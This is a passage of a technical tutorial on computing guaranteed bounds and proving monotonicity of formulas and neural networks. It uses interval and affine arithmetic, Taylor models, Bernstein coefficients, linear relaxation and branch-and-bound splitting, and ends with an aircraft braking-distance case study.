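Later work is more encouraging for monotonic functions. Baader, Müller and colleagues (2023) show in *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* that for any monotonic piecewise linear function of one input, some ReLU network computes it with exact interval bounds on every box. They build the network from steps of the form 1 − ReLU(1 − ReLU(x − i)), in which x occurs only once. Adding five such steps, with i = 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8, is another way to compute the staircase above. The two minus signs in each step cancel in its slope, so the slope enclosure becomes [0, 5], which proves that the staircase never decreases.

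With several inputs, even tighter methods can't always give exact bounds. Baader and colleagues study methods that enclose each ReLU unit's graph in a convex region, such as a triangle, instead of a box. For every ReLU network that computes max(x, y), each of these methods gives bounds that are too wide on at least one box, although the function is monotonic and its range over a box is obvious from two corners. *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (2024) proves that methods that enclose several units jointly can't be exact for all ReLU networks either, but that rewriting the network or dividing the input region can make them exact.

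### Diagnosing an undecided result

An undecided result can mean that the bounds are loose or that the constraint nearly fails, and the remedies differ. Comparing the enclosure with the range of values at sampled points helps to distinguish the two cases.

Suppose a slope must be at least zero. Let L be the lower end of its enclosure and s the lowest sampled slope. The result is undecided if L is negative and s is not. The true minimum lies between L and s, so L is too low by at most s − L.

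If this gap is small, the bounds are nearly exact, even if the sample is poor. The true minimum must be close to zero, so the constraint barely holds or barely fails. Tighter bounds may still determine which, but it makes sense to first search for a counterexample near the lowest sampled point and ask whether the requirement should include a tolerance.

A large gap usually means the bounds are loose. In the running example, a sample that includes the point (0.5, 0.5) gives s = 0.25, while L is −0.5. In Mao and colleagues' example of a small classifier, a difference between outputs must stay below zero. Its true maximum is −0.3, but the interval bound is 0.6. In both cases the constraint holds comfortably, and the user needs tighter bounds or smaller boxes.

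The sample could also have missed a narrow dip where the constraint fails, and the gap would then make the bound look loose. A downhill search from the lowest few sampled points reduces this risk but doesn't eliminate it.

Both problems can occur together. If s is 0.002 and L is −40, the bounds are very loose, but the constraint has at most 0.002 to spare. A proof can succeed only if the error in the lower bound falls below that margin, which may take extremely small boxes at the linear rate.

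The same comparison can show where the looseness starts. A program can record the sampled range of every intermediate result and find the first one whose enclosure is much wider. In the running example, the enclosures of x² and x match their true ranges, but x² − x has a true range of [−0.25, 0] and an enclosure of [−1, 1], so the looseness starts at the subtraction. In a network, the program can compare layer by layer. If the gap is already large after the first few layers, later layers will probably widen it.

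## Getting tighter bounds without splitting the box

In the running example, the enclosure of the slope g = x² − x + y is [−0.5, 2], which contains negative values and so does not prove that f increases in x. Splitting the box would tighten the enclosure, but it multiplies the number of evaluations. Several other methods get tighter bounds from a single pass over the whole box. Kronberger and colleagues suggested one of them, affine arithmetic, because their wide interval bounds might have led their algorithms to reject good formulas.

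### Rewriting the formula

Interval bounds are exact for a continuous formula in which each variable appears once, so the simplest remedy is to look for an equivalent formula with fewer repetitions. For the slope, completing the square is enough:

x² − x + y = (x − 0.5)² + y − 0.25.

On the box, x − 0.5 lies in [−0.5, 0.5] and its square lies in [0, 0.25]. Adding [0.5, 1] and subtracting 0.25 gives [0.25, 1], which is the exact range of the slope in x. The slope is at least 0.25, so f increases in x. It also increases in y, as shown in an earlier section, so its values at two corners are enough to prove that it stays between 0 and 1.

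Any quadratic in one variable, and some quotients, can be rewritten so that each variable appears only once. The previous section used (x − y)/(x + y) with x in [6, 8] and y in [2, 4], where the enclosure was [0.167, 0.75] and the true range [0.2, 0.6]. Dividing top and bottom by y gives 1 − 2/(1 + x/y), which contains each variable once and gives exactly [0.2, 0.6]. This formula is undefined at y = 0, although the original is not, so it can't be used on a box where y can be zero. If x can't be zero there, dividing by x instead gives 2/(1 + y/x) − 1, which is defined at y = 0.

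A partial rewrite may tighten only one bound. Factoring the slope as x(x − 1) + y gives [−0.5, 1]. The upper bound is now exact, but the lower bound is unchanged because x still appears twice. Many formulas can't be written without repeating a variable, so the program has to compute their bounds another way.

### The mean value form

The mean value form starts from the value at the centre of the box and adds the most that each input could change it. If c is the centre, Xᵢ the interval of input i, and Gᵢ an enclosure of the partial derivative in that input, then every value of g lies in

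g(c) + G₁ · (X₁ − c₁) + … + G_d · (X_d − c_d).

This follows from the mean value theorem, applied along the straight line from the centre to any other point of the box.

For the slope, the centre is (0.5, 0.75) and g is 0.5 there. Its derivative in x is 2x − 1, which lies in [−1, 1], and x − 0.5 lies in [−0.5, 0.5], so their product lies in [−0.5, 0.5]. The derivative in y is 1, which contributes [−0.25, 0.25]. Adding both terms to 0.5 gives [−0.25, 1.25]. This is tighter than [−0.5, 2] at both ends, but the lower end is still negative, so the constraint remains undecided.

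This form has an advantage on smaller boxes. The table compares the excess width of the two methods for x² − x on intervals centred at 0.25.

| Width of the interval | Excess, natural interval extension | Excess, mean value form |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |

The mean value form overestimates the range by an amount that shrinks with the square of the interval's width. On a narrow interval, the error in the derivative's enclosure is proportional to the width, and the formula multiplies that error by a distance that is also proportional to the width.

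On wide boxes, the same multiplication loosens the bounds. For x² − x on [−5, 6], the natural interval extension gives [−6, 41] and the mean value form gives [−60.75, 60.25], while the true range is [−0.25, 30]. Both enclosures are valid, so a program can compute both and keep the overlap. The mean value form also requires derivatives one order higher than the quantity it bounds, so bounding the slope of f requires the second derivatives of f.

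### Affine arithmetic

Plain intervals do not record that two quantities depend on the same input. Affine arithmetic does, by writing each quantity as a centre plus multiples of symbols ε₁, ε₂ and so on, each of which stands for an unknown number between −1 and 1. On the running example's box, x = 0.5 + 0.5ε₁ and y = 0.75 + 0.25ε₂. The calculation then goes as follows:

- x² = 0.25 + 0.5ε₁ + 0.25ε₁²
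- x² − x = −0.25 + 0.25ε₁²
- x² − x + y = 0.5 + 0.25ε₂ + 0.25ε₁²

In the second line, the 0.5ε₁ from x² cancels the 0.5ε₁ from x. That leaves ε₁ only as ε₁², which lies between 0 and 1, so the slope lies in [0.25, 1], its exact range.

The last step depends on recognising the square. General software has to multiply any two affine forms, and the result must also be linear in the symbols. Pennachin and colleagues keep the linear part of the product and replace the rest with one new error symbol. To get its coefficient, they add the absolute values of the symbol coefficients in each factor, then multiply the two sums. Here, this replaces 0.25ε₁² with 0.25ε₃. Because ε₃ can be negative, the enclosure becomes [0, 1], which still certifies the constraint but with no margin. If y could go down to 0.4, the general rule would give a lower bound of −0.1 and fail to certify the constraint, although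 the true minimum would be 0.15.

In affine arithmetic, additions, subtractions and multiplications by constants introduce no error apart from rounding. In the previous section, ten layers of sums and differences made interval bounds 32 times too wide. With affine arithmetic, h₁ = ε₁ + ε₂ and h₂ = ε₁ − ε₂, so their sum is 2ε₁, and the bounds stay exact for any number of such layers.

Affine arithmetic can give looser bounds on products than interval arithmetic. Suppose x and y both lie in [2, 8]. Interval arithmetic gives the exact lower bound of their product, 4. The affine product is 25 + 15ε₁ + 15ε₂ + 9ε₃, whose lower bound is −14, so a program would reject log(xy) as possibly undefined. Pennachin and colleagues therefore also compute interval bounds at each non-linear step and keep the tighter lower and upper bounds. They report that this adds little computation.

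Every non-linear step also creates a new symbol for its error, so a long formula could accumulate hundreds. Pooling all these errors into a single term avoids this. Each quantity then needs only a centre, one coefficient per input and the pooled error, however long the formula is. But pooled errors can only add up and cannot cancel each other.

They wanted to make symbolic regression more reliable on new data. One version of their program used affine arithmetic in place of intervals only to search for hidden poles. Another also rejected formulas whose output bounds were too far outside the range of the training targets, a check that Keijzer had thought impractical with plain intervals. They ran each version 150 times on each of 15 problems and counted the runs whose final formula did worse on test data than a constant prediction. On the hardest problem, 6 sin(x) cos(y), this happened in 98%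 of runs with no interval check, 33% with interval arithmetic, 43% with affine arithmetic for poles alone, and 4% with the output check added.

So tighter bounds did not help much with finding poles. The output check made a large difference, but it also made formulas fit the training data somewhat worse on several problems. Pennachin and colleagues did not try the output check with plain intervals, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from affine arithmetic and how much from checking the output at all.

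### Taylor models and Bernstein coefficients

A Taylor model encloses a function in a polynomial plus an interval for the remaining error. The first-order version uses a straight-line approximation at the centre:

f(c) + ∇f(c) · (x − c) + R,

where ∇f(c) lists the partial derivatives at the centre and R is a box that covers the error. It resembles the mean value form but uses the slope at a single point, so all the uncertainty goes into R. Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation*, use it to enclose the equations of motion of a machine, with a bound on the second derivatives supplying R. For the running example's slope, the derivatives at the centre are 0 in x and 1 in y, and the error is exactly (x − 0.5)², which lies in [0, 0.25]. The enclosure is [0.25, 1] again.

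A polynomial of higher degree usually leaves a smaller error, but the program then has to bound the polynomial, and interval arithmetic may give a loose bound. Bernstein coefficients are well suited to bounding polynomials. Any quadratic is a combination of (1 − x)², 2x(1 − x) and x², and its Bernstein coefficients are the multipliers of these three terms. On [0, 1], the terms are never negative and always add up to 1, so the quadratic's value is a weighted average of the coefficients and must lie between the smallest and the largest.

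For x² − x, the coefficients are 0, −0.5 and 0. Adding y gives 0.5, 0 and 0.5 at y = 0.5, and 1, 0.5 and 1 at y = 1. The smallest of the six is 0 and the largest is 1, so the slope lies in [0, 1] and the constraint holds. The upper bound is exact because the largest coefficient is at a corner of the box, where the coefficient equals the slope. Writing x² − x as a cubic, with coefficients 0, −1/3, −1/3 and 0, raises the lower bound to 1/6.

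The coefficients also give a test for monotonicity that needs no separate derivative. The Bernstein coefficients of a polynomial's derivative are the differences between the polynomial's neighbouring coefficients, times a positive constant. If the coefficients never fall from one to the next, neither does the polynomial. For a fixed y, the running example's f is a cubic in x with these coefficients:

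0, y/3, (2y − 0.5)/3, y − 1/6.

The differences are y/3, (y − 0.5)/3 and y/3. None is negative when y is at least 0.5, so the test certifies that f increases in x on the whole box. At y = 0.3, which is outside the box, the middle difference is negative and the test fails, although f still increases there.

*BernBRS* (Albool and Shoukry, 2026) applies this test to the activation functions of neural networks, which are polynomials with learned Bernstein coefficients. Its program works backwards from a required output to the inputs that can produce it. When the test certifies that an activation is monotonic on an interval, the program can invert it by repeatedly halving that interval. Each certificate covers only one activation on one interval, and whether the whole network is monotonic also depends on how the weights combine the activations.

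### Straight lines above and below

Linear relaxation bounds each non-linear step between two straight lines. On [0, 1], x² lies below the line x, which joins its endpoints, and above the line x − 0.25, which touches it at x = 0.5. Subtracting x from both lines puts x² − x in [−0.25, 0], and adding y gives [0.25, 1]. As in affine arithmetic, x cancels because the bounds are still functions of x when x is subtracted.

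For a ReLU unit whose input z ranges over [l, u], with l negative and u positive, the upper line u(z − l)/(u − l) joins the two ends of the graph. The lower line can be αz for any α between 0 and 1. The program starts with the output as a weighted sum of the last hidden units. To find a lower bound, it replaces each unit with its lower line if the weight is positive and its upper line if the weight is negative. This gives a linear function of the previous layer, and the program repeats the step until it reaches the inputs. The minimum over the box is then easy to find because it occurs with each input at one end of its interval. CROWN, a widely used method from 2018, works this way.

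In the two-unit network f(x) = 2 · ReLU(x + 0.5) − ReLU(x) on [−1, 1], interval bound propagation gave [−1, 3] for a true range of [0, 2]. With α = 0.25 for the first unit, the lower bound is

2 · 0.25(x + 0.5) − 0.5(x + 1) = −0.25.

For the upper bound, setting α = 1 for the second unit gives 2 · 0.75(x + 1) − x = 0.5x + 1.5, which is at most 2. The enclosure is now [−0.25, 2]. The upper end is exact, but the requirement f ≥ 0 is still undecided. Choosing α = 0 or α = 1 for the first unit would leave the lower end at −1, so some programs search for the best values of α.

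Boetius and colleagues note that the result would be exact for a network without activation functions, because linear layers need no relaxation. The error comes only from units with uncertain gates or from curved activations.

### Why a sloped bound on a derivative beats a flat one

The backward pass described earlier bounds a network's derivative by multiplying intervals at each layer. RecurJac, by Zhang and colleagues, tightens these bounds by using signs. If the derivative arriving at a unit from the layers above is certainly positive, and so is the weight below, their product with the gate is smallest when the gate is at the lower end of its interval. For the lower bound, the program can fix the gate there and merge the weight matrices on either side of it. This leaves a shorter product with fewer uncertain factors, and the program then repeats the step on that product.

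This recursion takes at most H times as long as the non-recursive version for a network of H layers. On a ten-layer image classifier, one run took 10.5 seconds on a single processor core, compared with 2.4 seconds for the older method. Zhang and colleagues also looked for regions where the slope with respect to at least one pixel never changes sign, which certifies that the output is monotonic in that pixel. For a two-layer digit classifier, the region was the entire input domain, but it shrank as they added layers. Their networks used leaky ReLU units, whose gates range from 0.3 to 1 and so never reach zero.

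If the arriving derivative J may have either sign, RecurJac falls back on intervals. Say J lies in [L, U], with L negative and U positive, and the gate lies in [0, 1]. The gated derivative then lies somewhere in [L, U], and the interval method uses those two numbers as flat bounds. Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Efficiently Computing Local Lipschitz Constants of Neural Networks via Bound Propagation*, use sloped lines instead:

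- upper line: U(J − L)/(U − L)
- lower line: −L(J − U)/(U − L)

The flat bounds are U − L apart everywhere. The sloped bounds are on average half as far apart, and Shi and colleagues prove that no other pair of straight-line bounds is tighter. More importantly, the sloped bounds still contain J, so later steps can cancel it.

For example, suppose the same J, in [−1, 1], reaches two units with uncertain gates, and the network subtracts one gated derivative from the other. Flat bounds give [−1, 1] − [−1, 1] = [−2, 2]. With sloped lines, the difference is at most 0.5(J + 1) − 0.5(J − 1) = 1 and, by symmetry, at least −1. The resulting interval, [−1, 1], is the true range if the gates can open and close independently.

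The bounds do not get tighter when the network has one hidden layer, because the derivative arriving at each gate is then a fixed output weight. For the two-unit network, the slope enclosure stays at [−1, 2]. Gate patterns that no input produces still widen the bounds.

### How much difference it made

Shi and colleagues measured the improvement using the local Lipschitz constant, which limits how fast the output can change within a region. They define it as the largest value, anywhere in the region, of the sum of the output's absolute slopes over all inputs. Every method gives an upper bound on this constant, so a smaller result is better. The table shows averages over 100 images for a three-layer network trained on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits.

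| Method | Average bound | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|
| Interval relaxation (RecurJac) | 1,091 | 0.22 |
| Linear relaxation | 688 | 4.95 |
| Linear relaxation with splitting | 397 | 52.23 |

The true values are unknown because an exact solver did not finish within two minutes. On a much smaller network, the solver did finish and found an exact constant of 12.13, and both relaxations came within about 2% of it. The advantage of sloped lines grew with the size of the network. For a six-layer image classifier, they reduced the bound from about 714,000 to 25,000, which may still be far from the true value.

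They also tested monotonicity directly, on a network that predicts whether a person has a high income from US census records (the Adult data set). For each of 100 people, they let one input vary over its full range in the data, kept the others fixed, and checked whether each method could prove that the predicted confidence in a high income rises with that input. The table shows the share of people for whom each method succeeded.

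| Input | Interval relaxation | Linear relaxation |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 32% | 40% |
| Education level | 55% | 58% |
| Capital gain | 0% | 5% |
| Capital loss | 4% | 7% |
| Hours worked per week | 95% | 98% |

Neither method proved a decreasing effect for anyone. Shi and colleagues conclude that the network learned little monotonicity in capital gains and losses, but the low percentages do not establish that, because the bounds may have been too loose. Each proof also covers only a single line through the input space, with the person's other features fixed, which is far less than a whole box.

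### The tools in 2025 and 2026

Shi and colleagues treated ReLU gates as unrelated. Vertovec and colleagues bound each activation's slope by linear functions of that unit's input, so the slopes of different units remain related through the network's inputs. In the two-unit network, the first gate is at least (x + 0.5)/1.5 and the second is at most 1 + x. Twice the first minus the second is therefore at least (x − 1)/3, which raises the lower bound on the slope from −1 to −2/3.

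To multiply two uncertain quantities a and b, they use McCormick's inequalities from 1976. If a is at least a₀ and b is at least b₀, then (a − a₀)(b − b₀) is never negative, and multiplying out gives

ab ≥ a₀b + ab₀ − a₀b₀.

The right-hand side is linear in a and b. A second inequality of the same kind uses the upper ends, and Vertovec and colleagues average the two. For x · x on [0, 1], the average is x² ≥ x − 0.5. This gives a lower bound of 0 on the running example's slope, which is just enough to prove the constraint.

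Their application is control barrier functions, which mark out a set of states in which a controller can keep a machine safe. The proof requires an inequality involving the function's gradient to hold throughout that set, so it resembles a monotonicity check. They verified six networks with tanh activations on a desktop computer with a modest graphics card. For a network with two hidden layers of 64 units, their method took 1.7 seconds, compared with 635 seconds for a solver that reasons about the exact formulas. The largest network, with 512 hidden units, took their method 145 seconds, while the exact solver ran out of time. Each proof took many passes, with the program examining between 1,432 and about three million regions per network.

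Bounding outputs works on much larger networks than bounding slopes does. Albool and Shoukry combine straight-line bounds on their polynomial activations as CROWN does, and test the method on image classifiers with up to 2.3 million parameters. Boetius and colleagues call bound propagation a key ingredient of the best current verifiers. The published successes in bounding slopes over a whole input domain are with small networks that have few inputs. In 2022, Shi and colleagues wrote that networks with tens of convolutional layers were still out of reach.

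### Which method to use

Rewriting a short formula is worth trying first. The algebra only has to be done once, and the new formula is usually as quick to evaluate as the old one. If no rewrite removes the repeated variables, affine arithmetic combined with intervals is a good default. Each operation takes work roughly proportional to the number of inputs, which is little for a formula with five inputs. The mean value form is easier to add to software that already computes derivatives, but it helps mainly on small boxes.

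For a polynomial in a few inputs, Bernstein coefficients are usually the best choice, since they bound the range and test monotonicity in one calculation. Their number grows quickly with the number of inputs. A polynomial of degree 3 in each input has 16 coefficients with two inputs and more than a million with ten, so affine arithmetic is the better choice when there are many inputs.

For a deep network, it makes sense to try plain interval bounds first because they take little time, and to use linear relaxation if they fail. An interval pass multiplies each weight matrix by a vector, while linear relaxation multiplies matrices by matrices, which takes up to about 100 times as much arithmetic per layer when each layer has 100 units. Linear relaxation also needs bounds on each unit's input to construct the lines that bound its output. Computing those input bounds by linear relaxation requires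 a separate backward pass from every layer, so the total work grows with the square of the depth. *BaB-prob* (2025) notes that interval arithmetic can supply the input bounds instead, which saves time but loosens the result. It also notes that linear relaxation runs well on graphics processors because much of the work can be done in parallel.

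## Splitting the box until the check decides

Enclosures tighten as boxes shrink, so a program that cannot prove a constraint on a whole box can cut the box in two and try each half. Computer scientists call this algorithm branch and bound. Branching means cutting a box, and bounding means computing an enclosure over each piece. The program keeps a list of boxes to check, which at first contains only the whole domain, and repeats four steps:

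1. Take a box from the list and enclose the constrained quantity over it.
2. If the enclosure proves the constraint, go on to the next box.
3. If it does not, test the constraint at one or more points of the box. If it fails at any of them, stop and report that point as a counterexample.
4. Otherwise, cut the box in half and add both halves to the list.

If the list becomes empty, the certified boxes cover the whole domain and the constraint holds throughout. If a preset budget of time or boxes runs out first, the result is undecided, and the boxes still on the list cover the undecided parts of the domain. ReluVal, the network verifier by Wang and colleagues, works this way. By default it tests the midpoint of each box, and it stops after a preset number of rounds.

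A proof of monotonicity must also cover pairs of points in different boxes. The straight line between two such points crosses finitely many boxes, and the output never decreases within any of them. Neighbouring boxes share their boundary points, so the output never decreases anywhere along the line.

### The running example in three boxes

The slope of the running example in x is x² − x + y, with x in [0, 1] and y in [0.5, 1]. The program only has to split the interval for x.

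| x | Enclosure of the slope | What the program does |
|---|---|---|
| [0, 1] | [−0.5, 2] | Finds a slope of 0.5 at the midpoint, halves the box |
| [0, 0.5] | [0, 1.25] | Certifies |
| [0.5, 1] | [−0.25, 1.5] | Finds a slope of 0.5625 at the midpoint, halves the box |
| [0.5, 0.75] | [0, 1.0625] | Certifies |
| [0.75, 1] | [0.0625, 1.25] | Certifies |

Three certified boxes cover the domain, so f increases in x. Cutting helps because it limits how much the two occurrences of x can differ. On [0.5, 0.75], they can differ by at most 0.25.

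For the two-unit network f(x) = 2 · ReLU(x + 0.5) − ReLU(x) on [−1, 1], one cut at 0 is enough to show that the slope is never negative. On [−1, 0], the second unit's gate is 0 and the first unit's gate can be 0 or 1, so the slope lies in 2 · [0, 1] − 0 = [0, 2]. On [0, 1], both gates are 1, so the slope is 2 − 1 = 1.

Both halves include the kink at x = 0, although the second gate is 0 in one half and 1 in the other. The proof still holds because the check on each half orders the outputs, and both halves include f(0), so f(a) ≤ f(0) ≤ f(b) for any a below 0 and b above it. The cut doesn't have to fall on the kink in this example. The enclosure is too wide only when both gates are uncertain, which requires the kinks at −0.5 and 0 to lie inside the same box, and a box narrower than 0.5 can't contain both.

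### Looking for counterexamples along the way

If the constraint is false, splitting the box will never prove that it holds, so the program can stop early only if it finds a test point that violates the constraint. This can take many splits if the program tests only midpoints. On the widened box from the first section, with y in [0.249, 1], the slope is negative only in a sliver around (0.5, 0.249). A program that halves x and y in turn, starting with x, needs 18 successive halvings before a midpoint lands in the sliver.

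Knowing a sign makes the search much shorter. The quantity x² − x + y rises with y, so its lowest value must be at the lowest y. With y fixed at 0.249, the midpoint of the x interval is 0.5, and the first test finds the slope of −0.001 that a thousand random points usually miss. (It helps that the worst x happens to be in the middle.)

A downhill search for violations is another option, and it is often worth running before computing any bounds. *Robustness Verification* (Ducoffe, 2024) describes this approach for a network that predicts stresses in an aircraft structure from 216 loads. A gradient search looked for small input changes that moved the prediction out of its permitted range, then linear relaxation tried to prove that none existed, and an exact solver handled the points that remained undecided. About 45% of the 1,000 test points failed the requirement, and the gradient search found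 all of these failures.

Wang and colleagues report that ReluVal found on average 50% more counterexamples than a leading gradient-based attack, whose success depended on where it started. Splitting makes the program return to every region where it has not yet proved the constraint, including those that gradient descent would not lead to.

### When the splitting stops

Suppose a quantity must be at least t, and its true minimum over the domain is t + m, so the constraint holds with a margin of m. Suppose also that on a box of width w, the excess width is at most K · w, for some constant K. The lower end of the enclosure is then at most K · w below the true minimum on that box, so it is at least

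t + m − K · w.

This is at least t whenever w is at most m/K, so the program certifies every box that narrow. Repeated halving reaches that width after finitely many steps.

In the running example, the margin is 0.25 and the excess width of the slope is at most 2w, where w is the box's width in x. With K = 2, boxes of width 0.125 are narrow enough. But the excess width counts the error at both ends of the enclosure, and only the lower end matters here. That end is too low by at most w, so we can use K = 1 and boxes of width 0.25. The program could stop at a width of 0.5 on the left because the error there happened to be small enough.

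If a constraint's margin is a hundred times smaller, plain interval arithmetic needs boxes a hundred times narrower to verify it. The mean value form needs boxes only ten times narrower, because its overestimate shrinks with the square of the box width.

The argument assumes that the excess shrinks in proportion to the box. Wang and colleagues prove this for the output of a ReLU network, but it can fail for the slope. The function ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) − 0.5x equals 0.5x, so its slope is 0.5 everywhere. On any box with 0 in its interior, however small, both gates are uncertain and the enclosure of the slope is [−0.5, 1.5]. If the domain is [−1, 2], halving never cuts at 0, because 0 is a third of the way along and halving only reaches fractions whose denominator is a power of 2. One box therefore always remains that the program can't certify. Cutting at the kink instead of the midpoint makes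 both gates certain on each side, so the program can certify both boxes immediately.

### Constraints with no margin

If the true minimum equals the threshold, m is zero and the formula m/K gives no usable width. In the running example, this happens if y can go down to exactly 0.25. The slope is then never negative and reaches zero at (0.5, 0.25). Any box [0.5, 0.5 + w] in x that includes y = 0.25 has a lower bound of 0.25 − (0.5 + w) + 0.25 = −w. This bound is negative at every width, and no test point can refute the constraint because it is true. The program therefore keeps splitting until its budget runs out.

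Such a constraint causes trouble only when its enclosure is too wide near the point where it holds with equality. The slope in y is x, which touches zero at x = 0, but its enclosure is exactly [0, 1], so the program certifies it without splitting the box.

Fernique and Pchelina (2026) used derivatives to solve this problem in a geometric proof in *On Dense Tetrahedra in Binary Sphere Packings*. Near the critical point, they bound the derivatives of the constrained quantity rather than the quantity itself. If the signs of the derivatives show that the quantity never decreases away from that point, the whole neighbourhood passes. In the example, the derivative of the slope with respect to x is 2x − 1, which lies in [0, 1] when x is in [0.5, 1] and in [−1, 0] when x is in [0, 0.5]. The slope also rises with y, so its lowest value on either half is zero, at (0.5, 0.25), and two boxes complete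 the proof. The method requires the user to know where the critical point is and to have a neighbourhood of definite size on which the signs hold.

Allowing a tolerance takes less work. If the program has to prove only that the slope is at least −0.001, it can stop once the boxes nearest the critical point are about 0.001 wide. If it halves boxes only in x, it needs 124 of them, compared with three when y starts at 0.5. The certificate no longer proves the original claim, because it allows f to fall by up to 0.001 as x goes from 0 to 1.

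Some programs set the tolerance on box size instead. In *A Dataset of Nonlinear Equations for Subdivision*, Xu, Lai and colleagues (2026) note that most methods that solve equations by repeated splitting fall back on this and accept any sufficiently small box as a possible solution. That is reasonable when the aim is to avoid missing solutions. In a constraint check, accepting a small box as satisfying the constraint without proof would be unsound because it may contain a violation, so the program should report such boxes as undecided.

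### The cost of more inputs

Cutting each of d inputs into ten pieces makes 10^d boxes, so the number of small boxes needed to cover a domain grows exponentially with d, as the number of test points does. Wang and colleagues state in a theorem that cutting every input into N pieces divides the bound on the excess width by N. However, their formula combines only the N boxes along the diagonal of the domain, and covering the whole domain takes N^d boxes.

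Branch and bound usually needs far fewer boxes than a uniform grid of the same fineness, because it stops splitting wherever the bounds are good enough. Even so, it can be too slow for functions with only a few inputs. Fernique and Pchelina had to bound how much of a tetrahedron the spheres at its corners can fill, as a function of its six edge lengths. For one of the five types of tetrahedron, this took almost five billion boxes and more than 11 days of processor time. They estimated that the remaining types would take at least ten times as long.

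They gave up on brute force and removed an input. A geometric argument showed that they only had to check tetrahedra in which two of the spheres touch, which fixes one edge length and leaves five to vary. A known slope also removes an input when checking a learned function. In the running example, it lets the program fix y at 0.5 and split only x.

Xu and colleagues describe cutting as a last resort in equation solving, because one cut tends to lead to cuts in all the other inputs. Solvers first try to shrink the box by discarding parts that cannot contain a solution. The same idea works for inequalities. A violation in the running example would need x² − x + y < 0, which means x > x² + y. Since y is at least 0.5, x must be above 0.5. Then x² is above 0.25, so x must be above 0.75. Then x² is above 0.5625, so x must be above 1.0625, which is outside the box. This proves that no violation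 exists, without any cutting. It takes some luck for shrinking to eliminate the whole box, but even a partial reduction leaves less to cut.

### Choosing which input to cut

The simplest rules split the inputs in turn or split the widest interval. The second rule depends on the units. For the used car, whose inputs span 300,000 kilometres and 20 years, it would split the distance 14 times before splitting the age. Rescaling both inputs to the same range avoids this, but the rule still doesn't account for how much each input affects the output.

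ReluVal uses a smear score, which multiplies the width of an input's interval by the largest absolute value in the enclosure of the slope in that input. The program cuts the input with the highest score. Changing the units leaves the score alone, since a slope per metre is a thousandth of the slope per kilometre and the interval is a thousand times as wide. (The pseudocode that Wang and colleagues print uses the upper end of the slope's enclosure instead of the largest absolute value, so it would underrate an input whose slope lies in [−10, 1]. This can slow the program down but can't make it certify anything false.)

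To check the slope x² − x + y, the program needs the derivatives of that expression. On the starting box, the derivative in x lies in [−1, 1] and x has width 1, so x scores 1. The derivative in y is 1 and y has width 0.5, so y scores 0.5. The program correctly cuts x. On the half with x in [0.5, 1], both inputs score 0.5, but cutting y next would waste a cut because the lower bound on the slope over the lower half of y would still be −0.25.

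The tie shows a weakness of the score. The score measures how much an input can change the result, but the looseness comes from repeated variables. An input that occurs only once may have a large effect without adding any excess width. Xu and colleagues list several refinements, such as comparing each score with the total for all inputs, but say the best choice is an open question.

### Cutting along a ReLU gate

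In a ReLU network, the program can split on the state of a unit's gate instead of on an input. In one case the unit's input is at least zero, and in the other it is at most zero. Each case has one fewer uncertain gate. With k uncertain gates there are up to 2^k cases, however many inputs the network has, so this method suits networks with many inputs and few uncertain gates.

When the program fixes a gate, it must also keep the condition on x that the gate implies. In the two-unit network, opening the second gate means that x is at least 0, which forces the first gate open as well and gives a slope of 1. If the program set the second gate to 1 but dropped the condition, it would bound the slope by 2 · [0, 1] − 1 = [−1, 1], which would prove nothing.

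The condition cuts the box at a point when there is one input, but with several inputs the cut is usually at an angle, and the pieces are no longer boxes. Hjort and Rezine (2026), in *Hyperplane Input Space Cuts for Neural Network Verification*, show why the angle can matter. They use a small network that computes max(x, y) on the unit square as ReLU(x) + ReLU(y − x), and the task is to prove that the output never exceeds 1. Near the corner (1, 1), every box that straddles the line y = x leaves the second gate uncertain and gives an upper bound slightly above 1, no matter how often the program halves it. One cut along y = x is enough to prove the bound, because the output is y on one side and x on the other. Checking the slopes would also prove it, since neither can be negative and the output at (1, 1) is 1, but that shortcut doesn't work for most networks.

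In deeper layers, a gate's boundary can bend. Hjort and Rezine therefore use straight-line bounds on the unit's input, which can produce a third piece in which the gate remains uncertain. They compared their program with ReluVal on ACAS Xu, a set of collision-avoidance networks for unmanned aircraft. Each network has five inputs and 300 ReLU units. Their program needed fewer pieces than ReluVal in about 94% of the tests, and in one case it certified 64 pieces where ReluVal certified 33,000. But it was faster in only about 12% of the tests, because each slanted cut requires solving several small optimisation problems.

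### Braking distance on a damaged aircraft

An aircraft that can estimate its braking distance can warn the crew before the aircraft overruns the runway. According to *Over-estimation guarantees for Surrogate Neural Networks for Braking Distance Estimation* (Ducoffe, 2022), the engineering models for such tasks usually need too much memory and computing time to run on board, so a small neural network has to replace them. One safety requirement is that the estimated distance should not decrease when the brakes get worse.

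Ducoffe, Gabreau and colleagues (2024), in *Certification of avionic software based on machine learning*, set out to measure how much of the domain breaks this rule, not just whether any of it does. Vidot (2022), in *Vers la certification des systèmes avioniques basés sur l'apprentissage automatique*, describes the experiment in detail. The network has 15 inputs and two layers of 30 and 29 ReLU units. Ten of the inputs describe the states of the four brakes. From least to most severe, these states are normal, altered, on emergency power, burst and released.

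These inputs are whole numbers, so the check compared pairs of brake states rather than bounding a slope. The network distinguishes 225 states, which form 10,800 pairs in which one state is worse than the other. For each pair, an exact solver (using mixed-integer linear programming, not interval bounds) looked for values of the remaining inputs at which the estimate fell, breaking the rule. If it found none, the pair passed. Otherwise, it looked for values at which the rule held. If it found none, the rule failed throughout. If it found some, the program divided the case further.

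The second round separated the values of the three other discrete inputs. The last three rounds cut the two continuous inputs into 25, then 100, then 400 cells.

| Round | Cases in the full partition | Proved | Violated throughout | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,800 | 88.43% | 0.03% | 11.54% |
| 2 | 259,200 | 95.89% | 0.45% | 3.66% |
| 3 | 6,480,000 | 98.05% | 1.12% | 0.83% |
| 4 | 25,920,000 | 98.28% | 1.29% | 0.43% |
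| 5 | 103,680,000 | 98.39% | 1.39% | 0.22% |

The five rounds took less than ten hours on a laptop. Only mixed cases went on to the next round, so the solver examined fewer than a million cases in all, although the final partition has more than a hundred million.

The first round alone showed that the network is not monotonic. The later rounds established that it breaks monotonicity on between 1.39% and 1.61% of the domain. In the mixed 0.22%, the only unknown is how much of each box breaks the rule.

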